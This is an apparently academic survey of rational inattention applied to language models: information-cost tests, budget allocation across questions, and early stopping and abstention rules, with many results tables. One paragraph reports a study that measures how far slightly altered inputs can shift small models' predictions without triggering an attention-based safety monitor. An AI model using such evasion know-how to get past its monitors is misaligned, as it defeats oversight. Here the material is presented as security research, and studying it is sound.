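Because the right information cost is uncertain, tests that don't depend on it are useful. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean found two conditions that hold exactly when some information cost could explain an agent's choices. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2017) describes both conditions and applies them to people.

"No improving action switches" concerns the use of information. Each action the agent takes must be the best one given what its choice reveals about its beliefs. With L = 3, a model fails this condition if it abstains on a group of questions where its preferred answers are 95% right, because it would do better to answer them all.

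"No improving attention cycles" requires that swapping the amount and kind of information used in one problem with that used in another never raises the total score before costs. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions worth 1 point and 80% of similar questions worth 5 points, with no penalty for mistakes. Its expected total for one question of each kind is 0.9 + 4 = 4.9 points. With the accuracies swapped, it would be 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3. No information cost can explain the model's original choice, since swapping the amounts of thought would have left the total cost unchanged.

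Dean and Neligh showed people screens of 100 red and blue balls and rewarded them for judging the mix correctly. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get it right. In one experiment, the screen had either 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to the person's chance of winning $40. Each person faced each reward 50 times. About 81% of people showed no significant violation of either condition, so some information cost could explain their choices.

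If the cost of attention is based on entropy, the log odds of being right should rise in proportion to the reward. Someone who is right 60% of the time for 5 points should be right 96% of the time for 40 points. People generally responded less strongly than this, and a cost function from the wider family with one more parameter fitted their behavior better.

Entropy also treats all pairs of possibilities as equally hard to tell apart. In the experiments with balls, people found it harder to distinguish mixes close to the dividing line. But the prediction of equal difficulty was reasonably accurate when the task was to identify the most common letter in a grid. A language model might likewise find it harder to choose between two nearly identical lines of code than between two unrelated ones, and entropy alone would not account for the difference.

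In another experiment, Dean and Neligh added an option that made information more valuable, and people became more likely to pick one of the original options, as the theory allows. Models in which attention is fixed and only the choice is noisy can't produce this result.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that an agent trivially satisfies the tests' two conditions if it is indifferent between all outcomes and has no information cost. If the researcher knows neither the payoffs nor the information cost, almost any behaviour can pass unless the researcher also requires a minimum margin. Laboratory experimenters avoid this problem by telling subjects the payoffs and the starting probabilities. They can also tell a language model the payoffs, but they have to measure its initial confidence.

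### Applications to language models

*Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory* (Zhao and Abdi, 2026) is the most direct application of the theory. Zhao and Abdi asked four commercial models, GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini-2.5 and Gemini-2.0, to label online comments as hate speech or not. The main sample had 400 comments, half of them hateful. They corrupted the comments by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting characters, at eleven levels from no changes to a change in every word. The models had no option to abstain.

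GPT-5.2 labelled about 88% of the uncorrupted comments correctly, but it let 79% of the hateful comments through when every word was corrupted. In Zhao and Abdi's two-stage account, corruption first hides some of the hate speech, and the model then treats the rest as a rationally inattentive agent would. They found no significant violation of the first condition (no improving action switches) in any of the four models.

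The study did not test the second condition, because the condition places no restriction on data from this design. Corruption changes how likely a comment is to look hateful, and the general theory lets the information cost vary freely with such starting probabilities. Testing the condition would have required changing the payoffs or the available actions. The study therefore supports the claim that the models use their information sensibly, but it gives no evidence that they adjust their effort to the stakes.

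Zhao and Abdi also estimated an information cost for each model, setting the reward for a correct label at 1:

| Model | Main sample (400 comments) | Larger sample (1,000 comments), same mix of corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.559 | 0.461 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.625 | 0.345 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.680 | 0.556 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.850 | 0.596 |

The estimates changed little when Zhao and Abdi varied the mix of corruptions in the larger sample, which they take as a sign that the estimates reflect the model rather than the noise. But the estimate for GPT-5.2 differs by almost half between the two samples, and the two OpenAI models swap order. The formula also fits loosely in places, giving GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 83% on uncorrupted comments, about five points below the measured figure.

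These numbers are also hard to interpret. With the reward fixed, lower accuracy always produces a higher estimated cost, so a model that can't recognise a misspelt insult would get the same number as one that could but saves effort. Zhao and Abdi also sent the models comments in batches, with the same correct label for every comment in a batch, to stop a hateful comment from influencing the labels of harmless ones. One obvious comment could then have given away the label for the rest of its batch.

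Other researchers have used the theory to infer a utility function that would explain a model's decisions. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that a collection of agents in different environments fits the theory if and only if it meets Caplin and Dean's two conditions. Zhao and Abdi describe studies of language models and image classifiers in which researchers add different amounts of noise and reconstruct a utility function from the resulting decisions.

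Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, apply the theory inside the model. A mechanism called attention sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when predicting the next one. The formula for these weights, softmax, also divides exponentials by their sum. Nguyen and Zhu use this resemblance to build a monitor of how concentrated the attention is. They then measure how far an attacker could shift a model's predictions by slightly altering its input without setting off the monitor. They found substantial shifts in two small, old models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M.

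This may be useful for security, but it is weak evidence that language models are rationally inattentive. The attention formula lacks the weights P(a) that reflect how often the agent takes each action, and its entropy is that of the attention weights, not a reduction in uncertainty about the world. Its counterpart to κ is a constant that the model's designers set, so it doesn't change with the stakes. Softmax formulas can also come from different assumptions, as when economists derive the ordinary logit formula from random variation in people's tastes, with no information cost.

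A more informative experiment would give a model the same questions under several announced penalties and let it choose how long to think. Applying Caplin and Dean's second condition to the results would test whether the model thinks more when thinking is more valuable.

### Does the theory fit a system that thinks in tokens?

Providers charge for tokens rather than for the uncertainty those tokens remove, and *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) notes that they charge for computation even if it adds little to the quality of the answer. A thousand tokens cost the same whether they restate the question or find the mistake. *ARES* (2025) argues that information about the answer is concentrated in the parts of a reasoning trace where the model is unsure what to write next, and that the other steps add almost none.

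A defender of the theory can reply that κ need not be a market price. Hansen and colleagues call it a "shadow cost" for this reason. The relevant quantity is the lowest expected cost of reaching a given level of confidence, and Morris and Strack show that a fixed price per step can produce a well-behaved cost of this kind. For tokens, this favors the constant-price formula over entropy, so the near-certainty in the tables above is probably too optimistic.

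The reply depends on each step supplying new evidence of similar quality, but sentences in a reasoning trace build on one another and may repeat the same error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) mentions a stopping method for reasoning traces with a guarantee like those in Wald's theory, but the guarantee assumes that the tokens are independent given the answer. Separate attempts at a question come closer to satisfying this assumption than successive sentences do, though attempts by the same model can still make the same mistakes.

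A deeper objection is that, if the reasoner is ideal, the theory gives no value to thinking that brings in no new facts. The ideal reasoner described earlier overlooks no logical consequence, so for it the answer to an arithmetic question has zero entropy from the start. The mutual information between the answer and any reasoning trace is then also zero. To apply to pure thought, rational inattention needs probabilities for a limited reasoner, like those that Hay and colleagues assign to the results of computations that haven't run yet.

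There is a good case for using such probabilities here. Sims originally studied information that people have access to but don't use because they can't process it all. What follows from the numbers in a prompt is arguably information of this kind. The probabilities can also come from frequencies. If 1,000 questions look alike to a model at first and its first answer is right on 800 of them, its initial confidence should be 0.8. Thinking then helps it tell those 800 from the other 200, though a perfect reasoner would never have confused them.

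This gives entropy a meaning, but it doesn't justify the penalty κ places on reducing it. Someone might be 50–50 on both whether 8,633 is prime and whether a famous open conjecture is true. Each question has one bit of uncertainty, so at a given κ, the entropy penalty for settling either is at most 0.693κ. The first takes a few minutes of division (8,633 is 89 × 97), while the second may take decades. Using a different κ for each type of question would solve this, but researchers would have to estimate it beforehand on similar questions. If they choose κ after seeing how long the system thought, the theory can fit almost any behaviour, much as the stopping models of Fudenberg and colleagues can when the penalty for time varies freely.

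*IAPO* (2026), which presents a training method for shorter reasoning traces, avoids part of the difficulty by measuring how much each token reduces uncertainty about the model's own final answer. This quantity is well defined even for arithmetic, because the model assigns probabilities to what it will write. But a passage that leads the model to assign high probability to a wrong answer also reduces this uncertainty. Researchers still need questions with known answers to find out whether thinking brings a model closer to the correct answer.

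## How should a fixed budget be divided among many questions?

The stopping rules so far compared the benefit of each thinking step with a step cost c, set in advance. A laboratory that runs a model on 500 test problems, or a coding agent with a list of bugs to fix, may instead have a fixed total of tokens. Thinking longer about one question then leaves fewer tokens for the others, so the step cost becomes the benefit those tokens could have brought on other questions.

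Easy questions need little work, but the common rule of giving harder questions more attempts can put most of the budget into questions the model won't solve anyway.

### What one more attempt adds

Suppose a model makes several independent attempts at a question, each with its own reasoning trace. The model's pass rate p on that question is the probability that a single attempt is right. We count a question as solved if at least one attempt is right, which assumes that a verifier or some other method can pick out the right answer. For now, we ignore penalties for wrong answers.

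The chance of solving the question in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Attempt number k + 1 makes a difference only if the first k all fail and it succeeds, so it adds

p(1 − p)^k.

The tenth attempt raises the probability of solving a question by 0.009 if the pass rate is 0.01, by 0.039 if it is 0.1, and by 0.004 if it is 0.4. At a pass rate of 0.9 it adds almost nothing, because the model has almost certainly solved the question already. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero shows that, after k attempts, another attempt adds the most when p = 1/(k + 1). A second attempt is most useful at a pass rate of 0.5, and a tenth at 0.1.

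### The best division

To find the best division, let r = −ln(1 − p). The chance that k attempts all fail is then e^(−rk), and if k can take fractional values, a little more effort adds r e^(−rk) per attempt. In the best division, this gain has the same value μ on every question that receives any attempts. If it were higher on one question than on another, moving effort to the first would solve more questions on average. Solving r e^(−rk) = μ for k gives

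**k\* = max(0, ln(r/μ) / r).**

The budget determines μ, which serves as the step cost c, and a larger budget lowers μ. A question with r below μ gets no attempts, because even the first would add too little. Above that level, k\* rises with r until r = eμ (about 2.7 times μ) and then falls, so questions of medium difficulty get the most attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) derives the formula this way and relates it to B. O. Koopman's 1957 result on distributing search effort.

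The table applies it to four questions, first with 8 attempts in total and then with 200. The allocations in the whole-number columns are exactly optimal and come from giving each attempt in turn to the question where it adds most.

| Pass rate | r | 8 attempts: formula | 8 attempts: whole numbers | 200 attempts: formula | 200 attempts: whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 149.8 | 149 |
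| 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.9 | 2 | 36.6 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 0.511 | 3.7 | 4 | 10.6 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 |

With 8 attempts, μ is 0.078 and the best division gives the hardest question no attempts. On average, 2.05 questions are solved under this division, compared with 1.84 when each question gets two attempts and 1.76 when the questions get 3, 2, 2 and 1 attempts, from hardest to easiest.

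With 200 attempts, μ falls to 0.0022, and the right rule is to give harder questions more attempts. The hardest question receives three quarters of the budget, and the average number of questions solved is 3.75, compared with 3.39 for an equal split.

The first attempt on the hardest question adds 0.01. Thirty-two attempts on the other three questions each add more, so the hardest question should get none until the budget reaches 33 attempts. Whether a question is worth attempting therefore depends on the budget as well as the model.

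### Testing the common rule

Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation unevenly among inputs to language models. In at least 13 of them, the hardest questions get the most attempts, even questions the model has no realistic chance of answering. Most of the others allocate something other than attempts, such as the length of reasoning traces. The count is approximate because language models did much of the work of screening and classifying the papers. A second coder agreed on 41 of 50 sampled papers.

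The best of these rules comes from *Know What You Don't Know* (2025). It gives each question enough attempts to reach a target chance of success, up to a cap. For a target of 95%, the four questions above would need 299, 29, 6 and 2 attempts. With only 8 attempts available, the cap must drop to 2, so every question gets 2 attempts, as in an equal split. With 200 attempts, the cap is 163 and the rule solves 3.70 questions on average, achieving 86% of the possible improvement over an equal split.

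Bae found the same pattern in real data, using thousands of stored attempts per problem by open models such as Pythia, Gemma and Llama. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and CodeContests (programming). The budget averaged 16 attempts per problem. Every rule used the true pass rates, so bad estimates of difficulty can't explain the results. The last column shows a cruder rule that sorts problems into three tiers and gives them attempts in the ratio 21:30:45, with the most going to the hardest.

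| Problems and model | Mean pass rate | Best division's gain over an equal split (points) | Share captured by the 95% target rule | Share captured by three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 8.4 | 0% | −34% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.074 | 6.0 | 2% | −16% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 0.093 | 7.4 | 13% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 6.3 | 50% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.479 | 7.6 | 74% | 32% |
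| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 1.9 | 93% | 28% |

The mean pass rate multiplied by the average number of attempts is a useful guide to how well the 95% target rule will work. When this product was 4 or more, the rule captured at least half of the possible gain. When it was 1.5 or less, the rule captured at most 13%. Bae had no data in between. Several of the 13 papers tested their rules mainly in settings where the product was above 4, and there the rules were probably close to the best available. They work less well when applied to a weaker model, a harder test or a smaller budget.

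Some methods give more computation to the questions where it is likely to help most. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) trained a model to predict how much each question would gain from more computation, and cut computation by up to half with no loss of quality. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), Zhai, Li and Xiao set a penalty for using computation, find the best amount for each question under that penalty, and adjust the penalty until the average computation per question meets the budget. They then train a small classifier to imitate those choices on new questions. On MATH, accuracy was up to 12.8% higher (relative) than with equal or rule-of-thumb divisions.

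*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) starts from the same p(1 − p)^k formula but needs no trained predictor. The method attempts every question twice, then divides the rest of the budget evenly among the questions where the two answers disagree. A majority vote picks the final answer. Across five open models and five sets of problems, average accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than with an equal split across all questions.

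Two attempts, though, are too few to distinguish a question that the model solves half the time from one that it never solves but answers differently each time. They also fail to identify questions on which the model repeats the same mistake. Nguyen acknowledges that majority voting creates another problem, because the formula counts questions with at least one right attempt, and a single right answer can be outvoted. If the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

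### Knowing which questions are solvable

With a verifier, the model can make one attempt at a time and drop each question once it is solved. Each failure is evidence that a question is hard, so if nothing else distinguishes the unsolved questions, the best one to try next is the one with the fewest failures so far. The model therefore takes turns among the unsolved questions.

To do better, the system needs a prior, meaning information about the pass rates that is available before the first attempt. Bae took priors from a related model's past results on the same problems. The main policy, Thompson Sampling, draws a random pass rate for each question from that question's current probability distribution, then tries the question with the highest draw. This favours questions that seem likely to be solved but still tries others occasionally.

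On the hardest workload, MATH with Pythia-1.4B, taking turns among the problems solved 14% of them at an average of 16 attempts per problem. Thompson Sampling with a prior from the larger Pythia-6.9B solved 27%. Without that prior, Thompson Sampling did no better than taking turns. Two other policies gained about as much from the same prior, so the prior mattered far more than the choice of policy.

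Bae then added noise to the prior to see how accurate it had to be, measuring accuracy by rank correlation with the true pass rates (1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated). The gain from Thompson Sampling shrank steadily as the correlation fell and vanished at 0.3 to 0.4. Difficulty ratings that strong models made from the problem text barely reached that level for the weakest models, so they were a poor guide to what those models would get wrong. Ratings by Gemini and Claude correlated at about 0.8 with the pass rates of Llama-3-70B but at less than about 0.4 with those of the Pythia models, and the gain on the Pythia workloads was at most 1.7 points.

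The gain also depends on a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers. In a separate set of runs on the same workload, the gain was 11.1 points with a perfect verifier, 6.7 points when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and 0.6 points when it accepted 5%. Rejecting 20% of right answers did no harm, because the model could try again. But once the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the model never tries that question again, and the verifier has many chances to make this mistake on a question the model never solves. At a 5% error rate, it accepts at least one of 16 wrong answers 56% of the time.

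These figures do not include the penalty L. In the runs with the 5% error rate, taking turns solved 12.7% of the problems and ended with an accepted wrong answer on 79.4%. At L = 1, this loses about 67 points per 100 problems, whereas abstaining on all of them would have lost nothing. Repeated attempts at hard questions therefore need a much stricter check than the one in the earlier examples, which passed 20% of wrong answers. On a question with a pass rate of 0.01, an answer that passed that check would be right only about 4% of the time.

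Bae's evidence comes mainly from replaying stored attempts by models of up to 70 billion parameters. A repeat with fresh attempts by small Qwen2.5 models confirmed a gain on hard problems with a small budget. On an easier workload, where taking turns already solved 91%, relying fully on the prior lost 4.2 points because it steered attempts away from the few remaining hard problems. Mixing the prior with a neutral one removed most or all of such losses.

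The analysis also assumes that attempts are independent and either right or wrong, and it doesn't cover frontier reasoning models or open-ended tasks. Above all, the method needs past results on the same questions. Developers have such results when they rerun a benchmark or train repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, but a chatbot that receives a new question has none.

### Do models ration their own effort?

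In the experiments above, outside software divided the budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can divide it themselves. Each prompt contained 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with a point value for each and a single token budget for all of them. The model could work on the problems in any order, skip some or return to them later. It wrote one reasoning trace, which ended when the budget ran out, and then gave its answers in a separate step that didn't count towards the budget.

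There were 50 exams of each length. The researchers tested seven models: five open models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They approximated the effort spent on each problem by counting the tokens written after its label in the trace.

| Rank correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
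| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Models used fewer tokens on later problems, especially in longer exams. They mostly worked through the problems in the order given. They used more tokens on harder problems, but this tendency was weaker in longer exams, where rationing mattered more. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models keep working once they have started a hard problem, rather than allocating more tokens to it in advance.

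The lack of response to point values is the clearest departure from the theory. If a question is worth v points, one more attempt adds v × p(1 − p)^k, so a 15-point question is worth another attempt at a much lower pass rate than a 1-point question. The researchers assigned point values at random, so difficulty can't explain the near-zero correlations. Poor token counting could explain why models run out of budget before the end, but not why they don't respond to point values, because comparing 15 points with 1 doesn't require counting tokens. This is evidence that the models don't adjust effort to the stakes as a rationally inattentive agent would, at least among questions in one prompt.

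As exams grew from 5 to 20 problems, the share of problems on which the open models did substantial work fell from 80% to 40%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached only 23% of the problems in the longest exams. The models also didn't choose well which problems to work on. In one set of 10-question exams, 32% of reasoning tokens went to problems that the same model had failed when given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens.

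Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model saw each problem separately. With the shared budget, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on 5-question exams but 5.0 points lower on 20-question exams, where all seven models did worse. Some of that loss may come from having 20 problems in one prompt rather than from dividing the budget badly.

Telling the models that problems differ in difficulty and that they should plan how to use their budget raised the open models' coverage of 20-question exams from 40% to 54%. But it didn't make them favour problems worth more points, and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

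### Planning in advance and learning to skip

A model might divide a budget better if it had to plan before it started. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) gave 20 models, some in two reasoning modes, sets of about 30 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other expert subjects. The budget for each set was half the tokens the same model had used to attempt every problem in it. Each model had to list which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each.

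The researchers scored these plans against the models' recorded attempts, on a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches a planner who knows every result and token count in advance. When each problem used as many tokens as it had in the recorded attempt, the plans averaged 0.10, barely better than random. When the models were held to their own allotments, the plans averaged −0.60. The models had allotted too few tokens to 80% of the problems they selected, typically about a quarter of what the recorded attempt had used. Splitting the budget equally among the same problems recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores.

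Even when the sets contained only problems that the model had already solved, plans with binding allotments scored below zero in 66 of 71 cases. Failure to recognise hopeless problems therefore doesn't fully explain the negative scores.

The damage is probably smaller than the −0.60 suggests, since a model that knows its limit may find a shorter solution. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta told three models their own allotments, accuracy rose in all three. But the models stayed within those allotments on only 37%, 16% and 6% of problems, so their forecasts of their token use were still poor. The models tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, are also weaker than the best current ones.

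Training can improve this kind of judgement. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to label each problem before solving it, either with a predicted solution length (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or with "skip". They first fine-tuned the model on examples labelled according to the length of its own solutions, using "skip" for problems it repeatedly failed. They then used reinforcement learning on three-problem exams with a budget of 1,024 tokens. The model earned a reward for a problem only if its answer was right and it had predicted the correct length range.

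In the toughest test, which put the hardest problems first and allowed only 512 tokens, training raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 685 billion parameters, scored 0.49 under the same limit. Part of the improvement came from better or shorter solutions rather than rationing, since the trained model also scored higher when the easy problems came first (1.08, up from 0.55). Putting hard problems first lowered the score by 73% before training but by only 14% afterward, which is clearer evidence of better rationing.

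The length labels helped only when tokens were scarce. A version trained in two similar stages without the labels scored 0.68 in the same test, but at 1,024 tokens it scored 1.19, slightly better than the 1.12 scored by the version with labels.

Zhao and colleagues note that their model must take problems in a fixed order and can't briefly try a problem before deciding to skip it. The "skip" examples were also chosen because of repeated failure, regardless of the budget. Under the formula, however, a question that should get no effort with a budget of 8 attempts may be one that should get most of it with a budget of 200. Raising the budget from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens hardly changed the trained model's score. The untrained model didn't benefit either, so the scores may be limited by what such a small model can solve.

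## How can a system tell midway that it should stop or give up?

Before starting a problem, a model has only the question to help it decide whether to skip it. Once it has written part of a solution, it can also use that partial trace to decide whether to stop. A stopping rule based on the trace requires an estimate of the chance of success, which is the probability that the current trace will end in a right answer.

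This differs from confidence p, which applies only to the current answer. A model may be two lines away from its first answer, or it may already have the right answer and later replace it with a wrong one.

The direct way to measure the chance of success is to have the model finish the trace many times from the same point and count the right answers. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran 256 complete attempts per question to get reference figures of this kind in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*. That is fine for research, but it uses far more computation than early stopping could save, so a practical estimate has to come from a method that needs much less.

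### Cheap signals

The simplest signal is the model's own estimate of whether it can answer correctly. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked models "Can you correctly answer this question?" and scored each question by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In mathematics this score was a poor guide, since abstaining on the lowest-scoring questions often left accuracy close to or below what it was with no abstention.

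A less obvious signal is how close the model is to stopping by itself. A reasoning model ends its trace with a special marker, and *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang et al., 2025) tracked where this marker ranks among candidates for the next token. Its rank improves quickly as the model completes its first full pass through the problem, well before the marker reaches first place. The paper's rule ends the trace if, for example, the marker enters the top five or stays in the top 20 for three sentences in a row. This cut token use by more than 30% on average, with about the same accuracy. The paper also found that if thinking ends too early, the model does the remaining reasoning in its visible answer, which makes the reduction in tokens smaller.

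Checking whether several attempts agree takes more computation, because the attempts have to finish. In *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B attempt each problem 25 times. They then called the same model eight more times, and each call reviewed the attempts and gave an answer. If all eight answers agreed, the system stopped. Otherwise, eight more calls reviewed the previous round. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, this reached 93.3% accuracy with 36 calls on average, compared with 88.1% for a single round of review that always used 50 calls.

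A probe is a small network that reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally at each token. Reading these numbers adds very little computation because the model has to produce them anyway. To train a probe, researchers mark finished traces right or wrong and have the probe predict that mark from every point in the trace. If the probe cannot distinguish between a set of partial traces, and 70% of them end in a right answer, its best prediction for each is 0.7. The probe that Davidov and colleagues used has about 10,000 parameters, while the models it reads have billions.

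A controller that reads the text of the trace can work with several models, whereas a probe works only with the model it was trained on. MetaCtrl, the controller described earlier, shortened the output of Qwen3-14B by 50.3% and raised its accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, although Wen and colleagues had trained the controller with a different model.

### Giving up when the fallback is worth more

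Davidov and colleagues treat abstaining as an extra action the model can take at any token. A right final answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and abstaining scores a fixed fallback value F between 0 and 1. This is the earlier scoring in different units, and F equals the answering threshold. If abstaining is worth 0 points in the earlier scoring, L = 3 corresponds to F = 0.75.

Their rule is to abstain as soon as the chance of success falls below F.

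If the estimates are accurate, this rule can't do worse on average than never abstaining. The two policies differ only on the traces that the rule stops. Suppose F, the reward for abstaining, is 0.5 and the rule stops 100 traces that each have a 20% chance of success. Stopping them earns 50 points, whereas finishing them would have earned about 20.

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule with a probe on two small open models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using problems from GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a much harder set of competition problems. The baselines judged each question either before the first token or at one fixed point early in the solution. The table shows the OlympiadBench results when each method abstained on 90% of questions.

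| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best baseline, before the first token | Best baseline, after 100 tokens | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

On GSM8K, both models got almost 90% of the questions right without abstaining. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was 92% when they abstained on a tenth of the questions and 99% when they abstained on nine tenths.

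These are large gains, but abstaining on 90% of questions also discards many right answers. Out of 1,000 OlympiadBench questions, Qwen2.5-Math would have answered 430 correctly. With the rule, it answers only 100 and gets 91 right, so it loses 339 right answers to avoid 561 wrong ones. The rule is better than answering everything only if F is above about 0.38. For Phi-3, the break-even value is only 0.11, because it had so few right answers to lose. Even so, 64% accuracy is too low when mistakes are serious. At L = 3, those answers would lose an average of 0.44 points each.

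The rule also saves tokens. Even when it abstained on only 10% of questions, its average stopping point was in the first half of the trace. When it abstained on 90%, it saved 92–95% as many tokens as a method that judges from the question alone and so writes no solution for the questions it rejects.

Raising F should make the remaining answers more accurate. With F = 0, the system never abstains, so its selective accuracy equals the model's ordinary accuracy. With F = 0.9, a trace finishes only if its chance of success never drops below 0.9, so at least 90% of the answers should be right. The guaranteed minimum rises with F, although actual accuracy could dip at some values if a higher F removes traces that would have recovered. The paper twice says that a lower F gives higher selective accuracy. This looks like a slip, because according to its appendix, higher thresholds stop more traces,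 and in its experiments accuracy rises as the model abstains more.

### When a poor trace may recover

Under this rule, the system gives up the first time its chance of success drops below F, which can be too soon. Suppose F is 0.5 and the chance of success has fallen to 0.4. Another 500 tokens would show whether the current approach works. Half the time the chance would rise to 0.75, and half the time it would fall to 0.05. Abstaining now earns 0.5. If the system instead uses the 500 tokens, then continues if the chance rises and abstains if it falls, it earns 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 on average. Waiting is better unless the penalty for using those tokens is more than 0.125 points.

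Davidov and colleagues call this difference the recovery surplus. They prove that their rule does at least as well as checking at any one fixed point, except for the surplus that the fixed check gains by waiting. If an early error can't be undone, the surplus is zero and the system should stop at once.

This scoring doesn't penalize token use, even though saving computation is the main reason to stop early. The highest expected score would therefore come from finishing every trace and deciding at the end. None of the baselines judged the finished solution, so the experiments don't show how much stopping early reduced accuracy.

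The paper proves that the rule is optimal for a model that chooses the best possible continuation at every token. But such a model's chance of success never changes as it writes, so waiting has no benefit.

The paper also proves a limit on how much the rule can gain. One token before the rule stops a trace, the chance of success is still at least F. If no single token changes that chance by more than 0.05, stopping a trace partway gains at most 0.05 points over continuing. Larger gains have to come from sudden drops in that chance, or from questions that look hopeless before the model begins.

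### Charging for every token

Other methods include a penalty for token use in the score. *OS-Pruner* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a stopping policy that continues only when the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the penalty for the extra tokens. Because the penalty is part of the training, changing it can require a new policy.

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* separates the predictions from the price. Its method, BELT, uses a probe to predict four things at each possible stopping point:

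- Now: an answer given immediately would be right.
- End: the answer would be right if the model finished normally.
- Later: a right answer will be available at some later point, even if the model then loses it.
- Same: the current answer matches the one the model would finally give.

None of these depends on the penalty per token. Suppose the penalty is 0.00001 points and the model has 10,000 tokens left to write, for a total of 0.1 points. If Now is 0.4 and End is 0.7, finishing gains 0.3 and is worth the penalty. If Now is 0.65, finishing gains only 0.05 and isn't worth it. If Now and End are both 0.4 but Later is 0.7, the model should continue for a while and stop before the end. For each penalty, BELT fits a linear rule to the probe's output using only 160 questions, and selects its settings on another 160.

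On five sets of mathematics problems that differed from its training data, BELT cut token use by 41% for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think, with no loss of accuracy. When a loss of one percentage point was allowed, BELT saved 46% on the Qwen model, compared with 45% for *OS-Pruner* and 25% for Thought Calibration, an older probe method. BELT's advantage over *OS-Pruner* is therefore mostly convenience. On the OLMo model, training BELT for five different penalties on token use took about 1/55 of the computing time that *OS-Pruner* needed.

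BELT's score doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a system that follows it never gains by abstaining. When a trace looks hopeless, the system stops to save tokens and gives a wrong answer. Davidov and colleagues include a value for abstaining but no penalty for using tokens. A medical chatbot would need both the value and the penalty to compare answering now, abstaining now and continuing on the same scale.

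### Predicting the remaining length

When a system loses points for each token it uses, deciding whether to continue requires both the chance of success and the number of tokens left. Suppose one trace has a 30% chance of success and 200 tokens to go, and another has a 60% chance and 20,000 tokens to go. If a correct answer earns one point and each token deducts 0.00002 points, finishing the first trace is worth 0.296 points on average, and finishing the second is worth 0.2.

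ZIP-RC, a method by Manvi and colleagues, predicts the quality of the final answer together with how much the model has left to write. A model's vocabulary includes some reserved entries that it scores at every step but never writes. Manvi and colleagues trained the model to use those scores as a grid of probabilities, one for each combination of quality and remaining length, so the prediction needs no extra pass.

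ZIP-RC uses the grid to manage several attempts at once. At each point it chooses which attempts to continue, drop or start so as to maximise

expected score of the best attempt − β × [α × total tokens + (1 − α) × tokens in the longest attempt].

Here β sets the overall penalty for computation, and α divides it between total work and waiting time. The first term depends on how much the attempts' scores are likely to vary. A second attempt adds nothing if the verifier would give every attempt 0.5, but it raises the expected best score from 0.5 to 0.75 if each attempt is equally likely to score 0 or 1.

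Predicting length and quality together matters because long traces are more often wrong. A system that will drop any trace still running after 8,000 tokens needs an estimate of how good those that finish sooner are likely to be.

| Model | Test | ZIP-RC | Majority vote | Dropping attempts by predicted score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 65.8% | 53.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Four tests combined | 92.2% | 91.0% | 88.9% |
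| LFM2-1.2B | AIME 2024 | 60.9% | 49.6% | 57.5% |
| LFM2-1.2B | Four tests combined | 86.0% | 83.8% | 85.8% |

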